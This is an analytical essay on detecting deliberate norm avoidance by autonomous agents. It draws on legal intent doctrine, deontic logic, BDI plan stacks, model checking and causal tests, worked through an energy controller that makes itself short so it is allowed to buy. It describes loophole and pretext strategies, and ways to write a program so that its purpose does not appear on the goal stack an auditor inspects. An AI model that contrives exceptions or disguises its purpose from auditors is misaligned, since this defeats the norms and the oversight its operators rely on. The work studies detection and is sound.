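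Defendants rarely admit their purpose, so juries have to infer it. William MacPherson, a New York police officer, paid $258,100 in cash into accounts at three banks over four months. He made 32 deposits, none of them above $10,000 and 23 of them between $9,000 and $9,200. On six days he paid exactly $9,000 into each of the three banks. The money was savings that he had apparently been hiding from a lawsuit that had just ended, not weekly income that he had to bank as it came in.

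No direct evidence showed what MacPherson knew or wanted. The jury convicted him, the trial judge overruled the jury for lack of proof, and the Second Circuit restored the verdict. The Second Circuit reasoned mainly that he had given up convenience for a laborious method, and that the method's only apparent advantage was keeping every deposit under the limit. His bank had also filed reports on large withdrawals he made in earlier years, so the jury could conclude that he knew about the reports.

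The same court, the Second Circuit, reached the opposite result in *United States v. Taylor* (2016). Dewey Taylor ran a liquor store in Buffalo, and seven times in twenty months he had split a sum of more than $10,000 into two deposits. But he usually handed both to the same teller within minutes, and his credit union's policy was to add such deposits together and report them. In the same period he made 17 single deposits of more than $10,000, two of which were only $100 over the limit. The judges concluded that no rational jury could find from this evidence that his purpose was to evade reporting, and they reversed the structuring convictions.

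The bare loophole resembles MacPherson's case, because the controller gives up 1 for a shortage that brings it nothing except permission to buy. The pretext is harder to identify, because helping the neighbour could also explain the shortage. Taylor's large deposits suggest that an investigator could check how the controller behaves when the exception is of no use to it. On an evening when the grid has no energy to sell, the genuine sharer would still give its 2 units away, while the pretext controller would keep them. An investigator couldn't make this comparison from a single evening's log, but might be able to from a few months of logs.

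### People who create their own defence

In criminal law, a closer counterpart to the energy controller is a person who creates the conditions of their own defence. Christopher (2017), in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, gives the example of someone who taunts another person into attacking, in order to kill the attacker in self-defence. According to Christopher, courts and legislatures mostly take the defence away from the person who contrived it, while most theorists would let the killer keep the defence but punish the act of contriving it.

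Robinson (1985), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, surveyed American states' rules on who loses a defence, which differed widely. Colorado allowed people to cause a small harm to prevent a larger one, but not if their own conduct had helped to create the emergency. A camper whose defective muffler started a forest fire would therefore have no defence if he burnt a firebreak to contain it. Several states denied self-defence to anyone who had "provoked" the attack. Read literally, that would apply to a man whose neighbour attacks him over the colour of his house. These rules depend only on causation, so they have the same fault as Lex, the ranking that blocks the purchase for every controller that caused its own shortage, including the generous one.

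Robinson's main example is a man who lights a forest fire that threatens a town, because he wants an excuse to burn his enemy's farm as a firebreak. Robinson thinks that burning the farm should remain lawful even for this man. If he lost his defence, he would have less reason to save the town once the forest was on fire. The farmer could also lawfully stop him, if he cared more about his crop than about the townspeople. And if a passer-by were burning the same field beside him, only the man who lit the forest fire would be committing a crime by burning it.

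So Robinson moves the inquiry back to the moment when the man lit the forest fire. If he intended then for the farm to burn, he is liable for intentionally destroying it, as well as for the forest fire. If he was only aware that someone might have to burn the farm, he is liable for destroying it recklessly. His liability is the same whether he or the fire brigade burns the farm. Alexander (2013), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, thinks that no theoretical problem remains once we judge culpability separately at each point in time. A person can be culpable when he causes the need for a defence, even if he is blameless when he later uses it.

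Robinson considers the objection that the schemer should be liable only for an attempt. The schemer hoped to cause an unjustified harm, but burning the farm turned out to be justified because it saved the town. Robinson replies that criminals could then reduce their sentences by first arranging for their crimes to be justified. He also argues that the harm has to be counted from before the forest fire, when nothing justified burning the farm, and that the schemer's act led to the loss of both the forest and the farm. The reply is convincing, at least when the schemer created the whole emergency. The problem of proof is harder to resolve. Robinson concedes that his proposal is complicated to write into a statute and that a jury would struggle to establish what someone had in mind at the earlier moment.

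### Four grades of culpability

Robinson's distinction between intending and risking the loss of the farm comes from a scale that American lawyers use for most crimes. The American Law Institute set it out in the Model Penal Code of 1962, a model statute that many states have drawn on. The Code has four grades, and for the result of an act they come to roughly this:

- Purpose: causing the result is the person's conscious aim. The man lights the forest fire so that the farm will burn.
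- Knowledge: the person is aware that the result is practically certain. He lights the fire to clear some land and is sure that the fire brigade will have to burn the farm.
- Recklessness: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. He realises that the brigade may have to burn the farm, and lights the fire anyway.
- Negligence: the person is unaware of such a risk but should have been aware of it. The farm never crosses his mind, though any reasonable person would have thought of it.

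The Code applies the grades to each element of an offence separately. All five versions of the energy controller buy energy on purpose, so grading the purchase alone would not distinguish them. The element to grade is the shortage that lifts the ban. The grades below are worked out for this example and assume that the controller knows the norm and its exception.

| Version | Grade for causing the shortage | Reason |
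|---|---|---|
| Loophole | purpose | it draws 8 in order to be allowed to buy |
| Genuine sharing | knowledge | it is sure to be short, but draws 8 for the neighbour |
| Pretext | purpose | it would not accept the shortage for the neighbour's sake |
| Outside shortage | none | it asked for 10 and did not cause the shortage |
| Mistake | none | there is no shortage |

The mistaken controller broke the ban, but not knowingly, because it believed it was short. If the meter had been giving odd readings for a week and the controller had registered them, buying without a check was reckless. If the controller had missed warnings that a competent one would have noticed, the purchase was negligent. If the meter failed without warning, the purchase was neither reckless nor negligent.

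For most crimes, the distinction between purpose and knowledge matters little. Someone who blows up an aeroplane to collect insurance on the cargo may not want the passengers to die, but few people would blame him less for that. In norm avoidance, the same distinction separates exploiting a loophole from an ordinary act of generosity, so a rule that punished every knowing defeat of a norm would be too strict. The structuring statute rightly avoids this by requiring a purpose of evasion as well as knowledge of the bank's duty.

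Robinson's proposal handles this case less well. Suppose the generous controller already expects to buy energy when it gives its units away. It then knows that the gift will lead to a purchase the norm would otherwise forbid, so Robinson's graded scheme seems to make it liable for knowingly causing that purchase. A possible defence is that the gift itself was justified. But Robinson holds that justification depends on the net benefit to society, not on the person's state of mind, and the neighbour receives the same 2 units in the pretext case. The gift would therefore justify both purchases or neither. Lex-O, the ranking that forgives shortages caused in pursuit of an approved objective, had the same difficulty.

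### Writing the grades as formulas

Logicians have tried to express these grades precisely enough for a program to reason with them. One attempt is Jan Broersen's *Deontic epistemic stit logic distinguishing modes of mens rea* (2011). "Mens rea" is the legal term for a guilty mind, and "stit" stands for "seeing to it that". In stit logic, an agent sees to an outcome if its choice guarantees it, whatever other agents or nature may do. Broersen adds operators for knowledge and obligation, so that each mode of guilt corresponds to violating a different obligation. An agent violates an obligation not to bring about a result if its choice guarantees that result, but it violates an obligation not to bring the result about knowingly only if it also knows what its choice guarantees. A companion paper from the same year, *Making a start with the stit logic analysis of intentional action*, adds intention.

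In a simplified notation, let c be the controller and S the statement that it is short:

- [c]S: the controller sees to it that it is short.
- K[c]S: the controller knowingly sees to it that it is short.
- I[c]S: the controller intentionally sees to it that it is short.

Genuine sharing is then K[c]S ∧ ¬I[c]S, meaning that the controller knowingly but not intentionally sees to it that it is short. The loophole and the pretext both satisfy I[c]S. In the mistake, S is false, so the controller has not seen to it in any sense.

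In the outside shortage, the pool will deliver only 8 units whatever the controller asks for, so every choice open to the controller guarantees a shortage. On the simplest definition of "seeing to it", the controller would count as seeing to a shortage that it could not prevent. Logicians can exclude such cases by requiring that the outcome not be inevitable. With that condition, [c]S is false in the outside shortage, which matches the result of Alcaraz's responsibility test.

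These formulas can express the difference that the responsibility test could not, because they have a separate symbol for intention. But the modeller has to decide when I[c]S is true by specifying which outcomes the agent intends, and the logic then derives what follows. It can show that an agent which intentionally caused a shortage violated a given obligation, but it has no procedure for examining a controller to determine whether it intended the shortage.

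Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) gives a program a larger part of the work. The doctrine is an old principle about acts that have both good and bad effects. In their version, such an act is permissible if it meets these conditions:

- No other rule forbids the act.
- Its good effects outweigh its bad effects by a set margin.
- The agent intends a good effect and does not intend any of the bad ones.
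- None of the bad effects is a means to a good one.

The last two conditions separate means from side effects. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote the doctrine in a formal language for events, beliefs, obligations and intentions, and tested it with a theorem prover on trolley problems. In one, a person can divert a runaway trolley away from several people onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to stop the trolley is to push someone in front of it. They gave the prover statements about what each event causes, how good or bad each effect is, and what the person believes and intends, and it derived that diverting the trolley meets the conditions and pushing someone does not. Pushing fails because hitting the victim stops the trolley, whereas the death on the side track contributes nothing to the rescue.

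In cases of norm avoidance, the condition about means can be checked against a causal model without information about intentions, but it doesn't separate the pretext controller from the generous one. Suppose the defeat of the ban counts as a bad effect. In the loophole, the defeat leads to the purchase, so the bad effect is a means to the good one and the act fails. The same chain exists in genuine sharing, where the shortage also lifts the ban and the controller also buys. If the program evaluates the whole evening, the generous controller therefore fails too. If it evaluates only the draw, before any purchase, both controllers pass the causal test. The program can tell them apart only through the condition about what the agent intends, and it receives the agent's intention as an input.

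### Requirements for a definition

Formal definitions of intention tend to be designed for a particular kind of agent. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, instead looked for requirements that courts could apply to any program, and kept his definitions only partly formal so that they would not depend on how the program works. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), which proposes a causal definition of intention that meets several of them, counts seven requirements. Five are especially relevant to contrived exceptions:

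- The agent must foresee that its action can cause the result. A freak consequence that nobody could have predicted is not intended.
- The result need only be foreseeable, not likely. Otherwise people could commit long-shot crimes with impunity.
- What counts is the agent's own view of what is foreseeable and what causes what.
- Intention doesn't depend on success.
- Means and ends must be consistent, so an agent that intends an end also intends what it does to reach it.

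The last requirement matters because the loophole controller creates a shortage only so that it will be allowed to buy, and a definition that recognised only ends would miss this. The requirement about success applies to a controller that draws 8 units to lift the ban and then finds that the grid has sold out. It still intended to create the exception, but an auditor who waited for a suspicious purchase would miss that intention because the controller never buys anything.

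The third requirement, on the agent's own view, also matters when judging mistakes. In a variant of the case, the controller misreads the norm and deliberately draws too little to create an exception, but the exception does not cover that kind of shortage. Nothing defeats the ban, so Alcaraz's measure of responsibility is zero. Yet this controller tried to create an exception, just as the loophole controller did, and failed only because it was wrong about the rule. The original controller with the faulty meter was wrong about the facts and was not trying to create an exception.

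Ashton also worries that a narrow definition of intention lets agents dismiss unacceptable outcomes as side effects. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) therefore defines "oblique intent", the lawyers' term for an outcome that someone does not aim at but knows to be virtually certain. The definition is practical because it does not require access to the agent's utility function, which describes how much the agent values each outcome. It suits a trading program that crashes a market as a by-product of making money. Applied to avoidance, however, it would again group the generous controller with the loophole and the pretext, because in all three cases the controller knows that a shortage will follow. Separating genuine sharing from the pretext requires knowing whether the gift is worth 6 or 0.5 to the controller, and the definition of oblique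 intent does not use those values.

### Doing without intentions

Some lawyers would rather not look for intentions in programs. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that today's AI agents lack human-like intentions. Laws on free speech, copyright and crime often make liability depend on intention, so people who use AI could escape liability for damage done by a program that intended nothing. They recommend objective standards, which other areas of law already use. Under an objective standard, a court compares conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, and does not need to establish what the actor had in mind.

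An objective standard would work for the bare loophole. A reasonable controller with nobody to share with would draw the 10 units it needs, so a court could condemn the short draw without a theory of the controller's mind. The standard would also be useful against the company that installed the controller. Anyone who sees the controller's values can work out that a deliberate shortage scores higher than obeying the norm. A company that never made this calculation, or made it and left the controller running, has arguably failed to take reasonable care.

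But an objective standard must treat the same conduct the same way, and the pretext and genuine sharing consist of the same conduct. If a reasonable controller may give away 2 units and then buy, neither controller has broken the norm, and any controller that wants to buy needs only a neighbour who will accept a token gift. If a reasonable controller may not do this, the generous one loses its exception. Congress would face the same choice if the bank-deposit rule had no purpose clause. It could forbid all split deposits above a certain total, which would make offenders of shopkeepers who had a busy week, or it could permit them and let MacPherson go unpunished. The drawback of Ayres and Balkin's proposal is therefore small where the contrived conduct looks odd in itself, and large where an honest agent might have done the same thing.

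Their premise may also be becoming outdated. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) cites experiments in which autonomous AI agents persisted in goals and formed their own strategies. It proposes factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without granting the system legal personhood. An approach like this lets courts still ask whether a system acted on purpose in avoidance cases. It also requires evidence about the particular system, and in the pretext example the most useful evidence would be the 0.5 that the controller assigns to its neighbour's comfort.

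## Agents whose goals and plans are written down

Evidence about what a system was trying to do is easiest to get when its programmers have written out its goals and plans, as in BDI agents, which are programs built from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. According to *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023), one only has to read a BDI agent's intentions in the code to find out whether it meant to cause harm. This works for the bare loophole, in which the energy controller leaves itself short so that it is allowed to buy. It works less well for the pretext, and a programmer can easily write a program for which it doesn't work at all.

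### Why an intention is more than a desire

The theory behind these programs comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that intentions cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires. He saw an intention as part of a plan the agent has committed to. Ana, who adopted a dog to get round the lockdown, could have wanted a dog for years without doing anything about it, while also wanting a cat and a spotless flat. Once she intends to get a dog, she has settled whether to get one and has to work out where to find it and how to pay. She also has to rule out plans that don't fit, such as moving to a flat whose landlord bans pets.

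Bratman used these roles to separate means from side effects. He imagined two bomber pilots who both expect to kill the children in a school next to a munitions factory. One wants to destroy the factory, and the other wants to terrorise the enemy by killing the children. Suppose a troop movement would help the war effort but also lead the enemy to evacuate the school. The terror bomber has to reject it because it would ruin his plan, but the other pilot has no such reason to reject it.

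To try the same test on the generous energy controller, suppose the pool offers it 2 extra units after it has given 2 away. If it accepts, it is no longer short and is no longer allowed to buy, so it ends up with 6, the value of the gift. If it refuses, it ends up with 9. It gave the energy away for its neighbour's sake, but it would stay short so that it could buy. An investigator who made this offer would learn why the controller stays short, but not why it became short.

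Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, turned Bratman's idea of commitment into a definition. A persistent goal is a goal that the agent believes it has not yet achieved, and that it will keep pursuing until it believes it has succeeded or cannot succeed. Roughly, an agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal of having knowingly done it. A weaker kind of commitment also allows the agent to give up when its reason for the goal disappears. Ana's commitment is of this weaker kind, because she would have had no reason to go through with the adoption if the government had ended the lockdown the day before.

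Cohen and Levesque introduce the problem with a household robot called Willie. Its owner asks for a beer, and Willie agrees but does something else. The manufacturer makes it more committed, and it then delivers a beer that the owner has already cancelled. After another repair, the owner asks for the last beer in the house. Willie fetches the bottle, smashes it on purpose and leaves. Its specification required it to keep a commitment only until the commitment was fulfilled or became impossible, so smashing the last bottle released Willie from the commitment.

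### The filling and the pain

A patient who intends to have a tooth filled may be certain that it will hurt, but she doesn't intend to be in pain. The simplest logics of intention imply that she does intend the pain, because in them an agent intends everything it believes must accompany what it intends. Logicians call this the side-effect problem. In norm avoidance, these logics would wrongly imply that the generous controller lifts the ban on purpose, because it knows that its gift will have that effect.

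In Cohen and Levesque's logic, the patient chooses among the futures she believes possible, and every future with a filling includes pain. But the pain is not a persistent goal. If the dentist offers an injection and she comes to believe that the filling won't hurt, she drops the pain as a goal at once, although she has neither achieved it nor found it impossible.

This solution works only if the patient could stop believing that fillings hurt. If she never did, and nothing ever prevented the filling, she would keep both goals for equally long and the definition would count the pain as intended. A programmer might well hard-code the generous controller's belief that a shortage lifts the ban. The controller could then never lose that belief, and the definition could count the lifting of the ban as intended.

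Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, handle the patient differently. They represent each possible world as a tree whose branches are the choices open to the agent. The worlds the agent believes possible are its belief trees. Pruning a tree to the futures the agent wants gives a goal tree, and pruning that to the futures it has committed itself to gives an intention tree. The agent intends whatever is true in all its intention trees. Each belief tree must have a pruned version among the goal trees, but there may also be goal trees that match none of the agent's beliefs. The patient can therefore have a goal tree, and an intention tree cut from it, in which the dentist fills her tooth painlessly, even though she thinks this will never happen. Because these trees contain no pain, she has the filling as a goal and an intention, but not the pain.

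The same device can remove means as well as side effects from what an agent intends. The loophole controller believes that it can't buy lawfully unless it is short. If a modeller gave it an extra tree in which it buys lawfully with a full supply, it would intend the lawful purchase but not the shortage. This case has the same form in the logic as the patient's, because the patient believes that fillings never come without pain. But the controller creates the shortage in order to make the purchase, while nobody seeks pain in order to get a filling. A plan can record that one thing is a means to another, because it lists the steps that the agent takes towards each goal.

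### How a BDI program runs

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues describe Gwendolen, a typical BDI programming language, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*. An agent written in it has a set of beliefs and a library of plans that the programmer supplied in advance. Each plan has a trigger, a condition on the agent's beliefs, and a list of steps. The trigger is an event, such as a new sensor reading or a new goal. The steps can be actions, changes to the agent's beliefs, or further goals.

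When a step sets a further goal, the agent looks in its library for a plan that achieves it and puts that plan's steps on top of the steps it hasn't yet carried out. This pile is called an intention stack, and the agent always works on the top item. A Gwendolen agent may have several stacks, and it then takes one step from each in turn.

The plan libraries below write three versions of the energy controller in a simplified form of this notation. They belong to the worked example and do not come from the literature. "+!" before a word means that the agent has just acquired that goal. The condition follows the colon, the steps follow the arrow, and "!" within the steps sets a subgoal. All three controllers also believe that a shortage lifts the ban on buying.

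```
Loophole
  +!stored : short        <- buy
  +!stored : not short    <- !short, buy
  +!short                 <- draw 8

Genuine sharing
  +!evening               <- !neighbour_supplied, !stored
  +!neighbour_supplied    <- draw 8
  +!stored : short        <- buy
  +!stored : not short    <- do nothing

Pretext
  +!stored : short        <- buy
  +!stored : not short    <- !short, buy
  +!short                 <- !neighbour_supplied
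  +!neighbour_supplied    <- draw 8
```

The loophole controller starts the evening with the goal of having energy stored. It is not short, so its second plan applies, and the stack now holds "become short" with "buy" underneath. To become short, it uses its third plan, which puts "draw 8" on top. It draws 8 units, its meter shows a shortage, and "become short" drops off the stack because the controller has achieved it. "Buy" is now on top, so the controller buys.

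The generous controller starts with two tasks, supplying its neighbour and then storing energy. It draws 8 units to supply the neighbour. "Short" appears only after that, as a new belief from the meter and not as a goal. When the controller turns to storing energy, this belief makes the plan for buying applicable. If it hadn't been short, it would have done nothing at this step.

The pretext controller also draws 8 units in order to supply its neighbour, but its stack contains the reason for the gift. Immediately before the draw, the controllers are working on these goals, with the most immediate first:

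| Version | Goals behind the draw | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Loophole | short, stored | buy |
| Genuine sharing | neighbour supplied, evening | decide about storing |
| Pretext | neighbour supplied, short, stored | buy |

### A rule for deliberate defeat

The traces suggest a rule. An agent deliberately defeated norm n by bringing about e if, when it acted, all of these were true:

1. The agent believed that e lifts n.
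2. It held e as an intention.
3. It held e as a subgoal of something that n forbade.

In the energy example, n is the ban on buying, e is the shortage, and the forbidden thing is the purchase. The rule gives these results, again worked out for the example:

| Version | Believed that a shortage lifts the ban? | Shortage an intention? | Subgoal of the purchase? | Deliberate defeat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
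| Loophole | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Genuine sharing | yes | no | no | no |
| Pretext | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Outside shortage | yes | no | no | no |
| Mistake | yes | no | no | no |

This answer is right in all five cases, while neither Alcaraz's responsibility test nor any of his rankings got all five right. In the outside shortage and mistake cases, the controller tries to draw 10 units and learns from its meter that it is short, so the shortage is only ever one of its beliefs.

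The rule also covers failed attempts, such as a deliberately short draw on an evening when the grid has sold out. But the auditor needs a record of the stack at the moment of the draw. A goal disappears from the stack once the controller achieves it, so inspecting the program's memory the next morning would be too late.

An auditor could also find plans in the library that the controller didn't use on a given evening. Suppose a controller with the loophole's plans finds one evening that the pool has already run low. Its first plan applies and it buys, without ever making the shortage a goal. The rule rightly clears it for that evening, but its second plan is still in the library, and the controller could use it the next evening the pool is full.

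### Purposes that the stack doesn't show

The results depend on how the programmer wrote the controllers. A different author might have replaced the loophole's three plans with one routine:

```
  +!stored    <- draw 8, buy
```

This controller draws the same 8 units, makes the same purchase and earns the same 3. But none of its goals mentions a shortage, so it fails the second and third conditions and is cleared under the rule. It may not have the belief about what lifts the ban, because its routine works without that belief.

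If an auditor added the missing subgoal by hand, they would condemn the generous controller as well. An auditor who knows that drawing 8 causes a shortage, and that the purchase is lawful only during a shortage, can conclude that the draw makes the purchase possible. But the draw also makes the purchase possible in genuine sharing.

Perhaps this controller has no purpose of defeating the norm, but its author had one. The author may have worked out that a shortage lifts the ban, and written the program so that it didn't have to work this out itself. Or a technician may have limited the draw to 8 to protect an old valve, and added the purchase because the controller would be short anyway. Both would have written the same line, so an investigator would have to look at design notes or ask the author to tell which happened, much as investigators do with people.

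The pretext can also slip past the rule. In the library above, its programmer made supplying the neighbour a way of becoming short. One could instead take the generous controller's library and add a condition to the gift:

```
  +!neighbour_supplied : shortage_lifts_ban    <- draw 8
```

This controller supplies its neighbour only when doing so will allow it to buy. Its stack looks the same as the generous controller's, so the rule clears it, but the added condition reveals the pretext. This may be the more natural way to write the pretext, since the controller would keep its 10 units if the exception didn't exist. Other programs choose between plans by comparing scores, and in those the difference would be in the number, 6 or 0.5, that the controller assigns to its neighbour's comfort. An auditor therefore has to read how the program chooses its plans as well as which goals it is pursuing.

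A programmer can also spread the loophole over two stacks. One plan makes the controller become short every evening, and another makes it buy whenever it is short. The shortage is now an intention, but it isn't a subgoal of the purchase, because neither plan refers to the other. An auditor could reasonably infer that the controller becomes short in order to buy, since it loses 1 by being short and the shortage serves none of its other goals. But the auditor would then be inferring the intention, as the jury did from MacPherson's 32 deposits, and no longer reading it directly from the code.

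The rule can also be too broad as a test of wrongdoing. The law forbids people to drive unless they have a licence. A learner believes that a licence lifts the ban, intends to get one, and does so in order to drive. She meets all three conditions, but she has done what the legislators hoped for. Deliberate defeat counts as norm avoidance only if it frustrates the norm's purpose, and inspecting the agent cannot establish that purpose.

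### Checking what an aircraft would choose

If an agent's program is written down, we can examine more than what it did on one occasion. In model checking, a computer works through every possible run of a system and tests whether a given statement holds in all of them. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster applied this technique to the ethical choices of an unmanned aircraft, first in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* and then in a 2016 article, *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems*.

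The prototype, Ethan, extends Gwendolen. It normally follows plans that comply with the Rules of the Air. If these fail or run out, it gets new ones from a route planner, each labelled with the ethical concerns it might violate. The concerns are ranked, with hitting a person worse than damaging the aircraft. Ethan picks the plan whose worst violation is the least serious, and uses the remaining violations to break ties.

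In one scenario the aircraft is low on fuel and can land in a field with power lines, a field with people, or on an empty road. It rejects the field with people because hitting someone is the most serious concern. Both other sites put important infrastructure at risk, but in the field with power lines the aircraft might also hit objects on the ground, so it chooses the road.

The researchers ran the check on a scenario in which another aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require Ethan to turn right, but the other aircraft keeps coming. The planner then offers a left turn, which breaks the rule about turning right, as well as a return to base and an emergency landing, which both risk a collision. The model checker explored every combination of these plans succeeding or failing. It verified, for each of the four ethical concerns, that if Ethan's chosen plan violates that concern,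 every plan it has not yet tried violates a concern at least as serious.

Each statement took 21 to 25 seconds to check on an ordinary desktop computer, and the checker explored 54 states. That is fast, but the scenario is tiny, and Dennis and colleagues leave open how the method would scale. They also used a stand-in for the route planner, with plans written by hand. Since the checker's language could refer to beliefs but not to ethics, they had to give the agent extra beliefs about which plans it had tried and what each would violate. They call this undesirable because beliefs added only for the checker could affect what the program does.

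Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a similar check from the 2016 article, this one for an aircraft making an emergency landing. The checker tried every combination of available landing sites and confirmed, among other things, that the aircraft would land on a public road only if no empty field was available.

These guarantees cover what the agent chooses and not what happens afterwards. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, explain the difference with two formulas:

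- □ ¬bad: nothing bad ever happens.
- □ B ¬bad: the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening.

Proving the first would require an accurate model of the weather, the engine and the other pilot. The second concerns only the program, so a checker can feed it every possible combination of sensor readings and see what it decides. The result holds whatever the world is like, but it doesn't rule out a crash. The other aircraft may copy Ethan's turn, or the planner may overlook a danger when it labels a plan. In a talk, Fisher summed up the approach as verifying what a system tries to do and why, rather than what it does.

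This is a serious limitation for most safety engineers, but it matters less to someone investigating norm avoidance, who wants to know what the agent was trying to do. Choosing which statement to check is a bigger problem. One could prove that the mistaken controller never buys while it believes it has a full supply, and the proof would be sound, but the controller would still break the ban whenever its meter failed. The same statement is true of the loophole controller, which also waits until it is short. To catch the loophole, the checker would have to apply the rule for deliberate defeat, looking for any possible evening on which the controller makes a shortage a subgoal of a purchase. This would need a record of which goal each subgoal serves, like the records the researchers added to Ethan. This check would find the loophole before the controller used it, but it would miss the single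 routine and the other disguises, as the rule itself does.

A proof that an agent obeys its ethical ranking does not show that the ranking is right. In another aircraft scenario, the brakes fail on a runway. The text describes a collision with a manned aircraft as the most serious concern, but the printed code ranks it as the least serious. This may be only a printing error, and the researchers did not report verifying that scenario. Still, an agent with its ranking upside down could pass any check that only compared its choices with the ranking.

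Dennis and Fisher came across a real error of this kind in a smart-home program that was supposed to turn on the lights and evacuate people during a fire. The program followed the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as a means to a good one. Its designers had assigned a small cost to having the lights on, to represent the electricity. This made having the lights on a bad effect, and since people needed the lights to find their way out, it was also a means to their safety. The program therefore did not evacuate them. Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved the written rules without noticing this, so they also want such programs checked against specific scenarios.

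BDI agents remain attractive where safety matters. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends them partly because the model checker examines the agent's actual code before it runs, without slowing the agent down.

### Agents that can decide to break a norm

Ethan may violate an ethical concern if every alternative is worse. Cristiano Castelfranchi, Frank Dignum, Catholijn Jonker and Jan Treur had already argued in *Deliberative Normative Agents* (1999) that agents should represent norms explicitly, so that they could recognise a norm, adopt it, and sometimes violate it intelligently. In their design, norms influence which goals and plans the agent considers and which it selects. An inspector could therefore tell whether an agent considered a norm and decided to break it, or never considered it at all.

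The BOID architecture, which Jan Broersen, Mehdi Dastani and colleagues presented in 2001, adds obligations to beliefs, intentions and desires. Each of the four components produces conclusions, and a priority order resolves the conflicts between them. The order determines whether the agent is "social", with obligations overriding desires, or "selfish", with desires overriding obligations.

In BOID, a social agent ranks obligations above desires, but it can still exploit a loophole. The ranking applies only when the two conflict, and an energy controller that makes itself short of energy removes the conflict beforehand.

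Explicit norms have a drawback, since an agent that can reason about what lifts a ban can also look for ways to lift it. But they make it easy for an investigator to check the first condition of the rule, that the agent believed the shortage lifts the ban.

### Language models inside BDI agents

Programmers have to write a traditional BDI agent's plan library by hand, which is impractical in open-ended settings. Many newer agents run on large language models instead, and researchers have been combining the two approaches. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), a comparison of older and newer designs, raises the question of whether a language model can genuinely believe or desire something or only simulates doing so. An investigator can settle for the narrower question of whether the written intention produces the action or merely accompanies it.

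In an ordinary BDI program, the intention produces the action. If someone deletes the goal "become short" from the loophole controller's stack before the controller finds a plan for it, the controller will not draw 8 units to achieve that goal. If the system includes a language model, whether the intention produces the action depends on what the model does in the system.

*Contemporary Agent Technology* describes NatBDI, a design in which people write the agent's plans in everyday language. The agent still goes through the usual BDI cycle, but it checks whether a plan's condition fits its beliefs by using a language model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another. The written plan therefore still controls what the agent does. The weak point is this check, because the model might treat "the pool was a little low tonight" as implying "the controller is short", and the controller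 would then buy unlawfully, as it did with the faulty meter.

The language model has a much larger role in *From Blueprint to Reality* (2026), a social simulation in which agents decide, for example, whether to adopt a new technology. Its central formula is:

Act ← BDI(f, B, D, I, S, M)

Here f is a language model that takes the agent's beliefs B, desires D, intention I, social circumstances S and memory M, and produces the action. The formula doesn't require the action to depend on the intention. An energy controller built this way could have the written intention "help the neighbour" and still draw 8 units because its listed desires included profit.

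One can test whether a written intention affects what an agent does by rewriting the intention, keeping everything else the same, and running the agent many times. If the actions don't change, the intention isn't influencing them. If they do change, the intention has some influence, but another purpose that nobody wrote down could also be affecting them. The same doubt applies to the reasoning that language models give for their answers.

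*The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) proposes a standard vocabulary for mental states that language models and logic-based agents could share. This would make records from different systems easier to compare and search. But a language model could fill in the "intention" field after something else had determined the action, and the entry would look the same as if the intention had led to the action.

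A language model can also write plans for a conventional BDI program to carry out. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), a survey, cites work that generates plans this way for goals the programmer has described only abstractly. The stack then determines what the agent does, just as in a hand-written program. But for the goal of storing energy, the language model might write a single routine, "draw 8, buy", that never mentions a shortage. An investigator could ask a human programmer about the valve, but a neural network wrote this line, and the plan library doesn't record why.

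## A causal test: would the agent still have done it?

When a plan such as "draw 8, buy" doesn't include a reason for the shortage, an investigator can ask what the controller would have done if it had been allowed to buy energy without one. A controller that wanted the shortage only because it lifts the ban would then have drawn its full 10 units. Several researchers have turned questions like this into definitions of intention. To apply them, an investigator must know what the agent values and what it believes its actions will cause, but not how it stores its plans.

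*The Reasons that Agents Act*, by Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, explains the idea with the example of Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance. The fire also destroys Alice's car, as Bob knew it would. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, Bob would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

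This is one of several proposals. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, describes the formal definition of intention as an open problem and notes that a well-known textbook called the attempt to define it "the road to hell".

### Decisions, effects and values in one diagram

Ward and colleagues state their test in a structural causal influence model, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with an equation for every variable except the decision. In Bob's case, the decision is whether to light the fire. Chance variables record whether the insurer pays and whether the car burns, and a utility variable measures how good the result is for Bob. Background variables with fixed probabilities represent luck, such as whether the fire takes hold. A policy supplies the missing equation by specifying what the agent decides given anything it might observe. Researchers have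 used such models to study honesty, deception and manipulation in AI systems, according to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026).

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) used these diagrams to ask whether an agent could gain by influencing a given variable. Roughly, an agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if giving X the value it would have had under a different decision, with everything else left as it was, would change the agent's expected utility. They proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility. Bob's diagram has such a chain through the insurance but not through the car, because no arrow leads from the car to Bob's utility.

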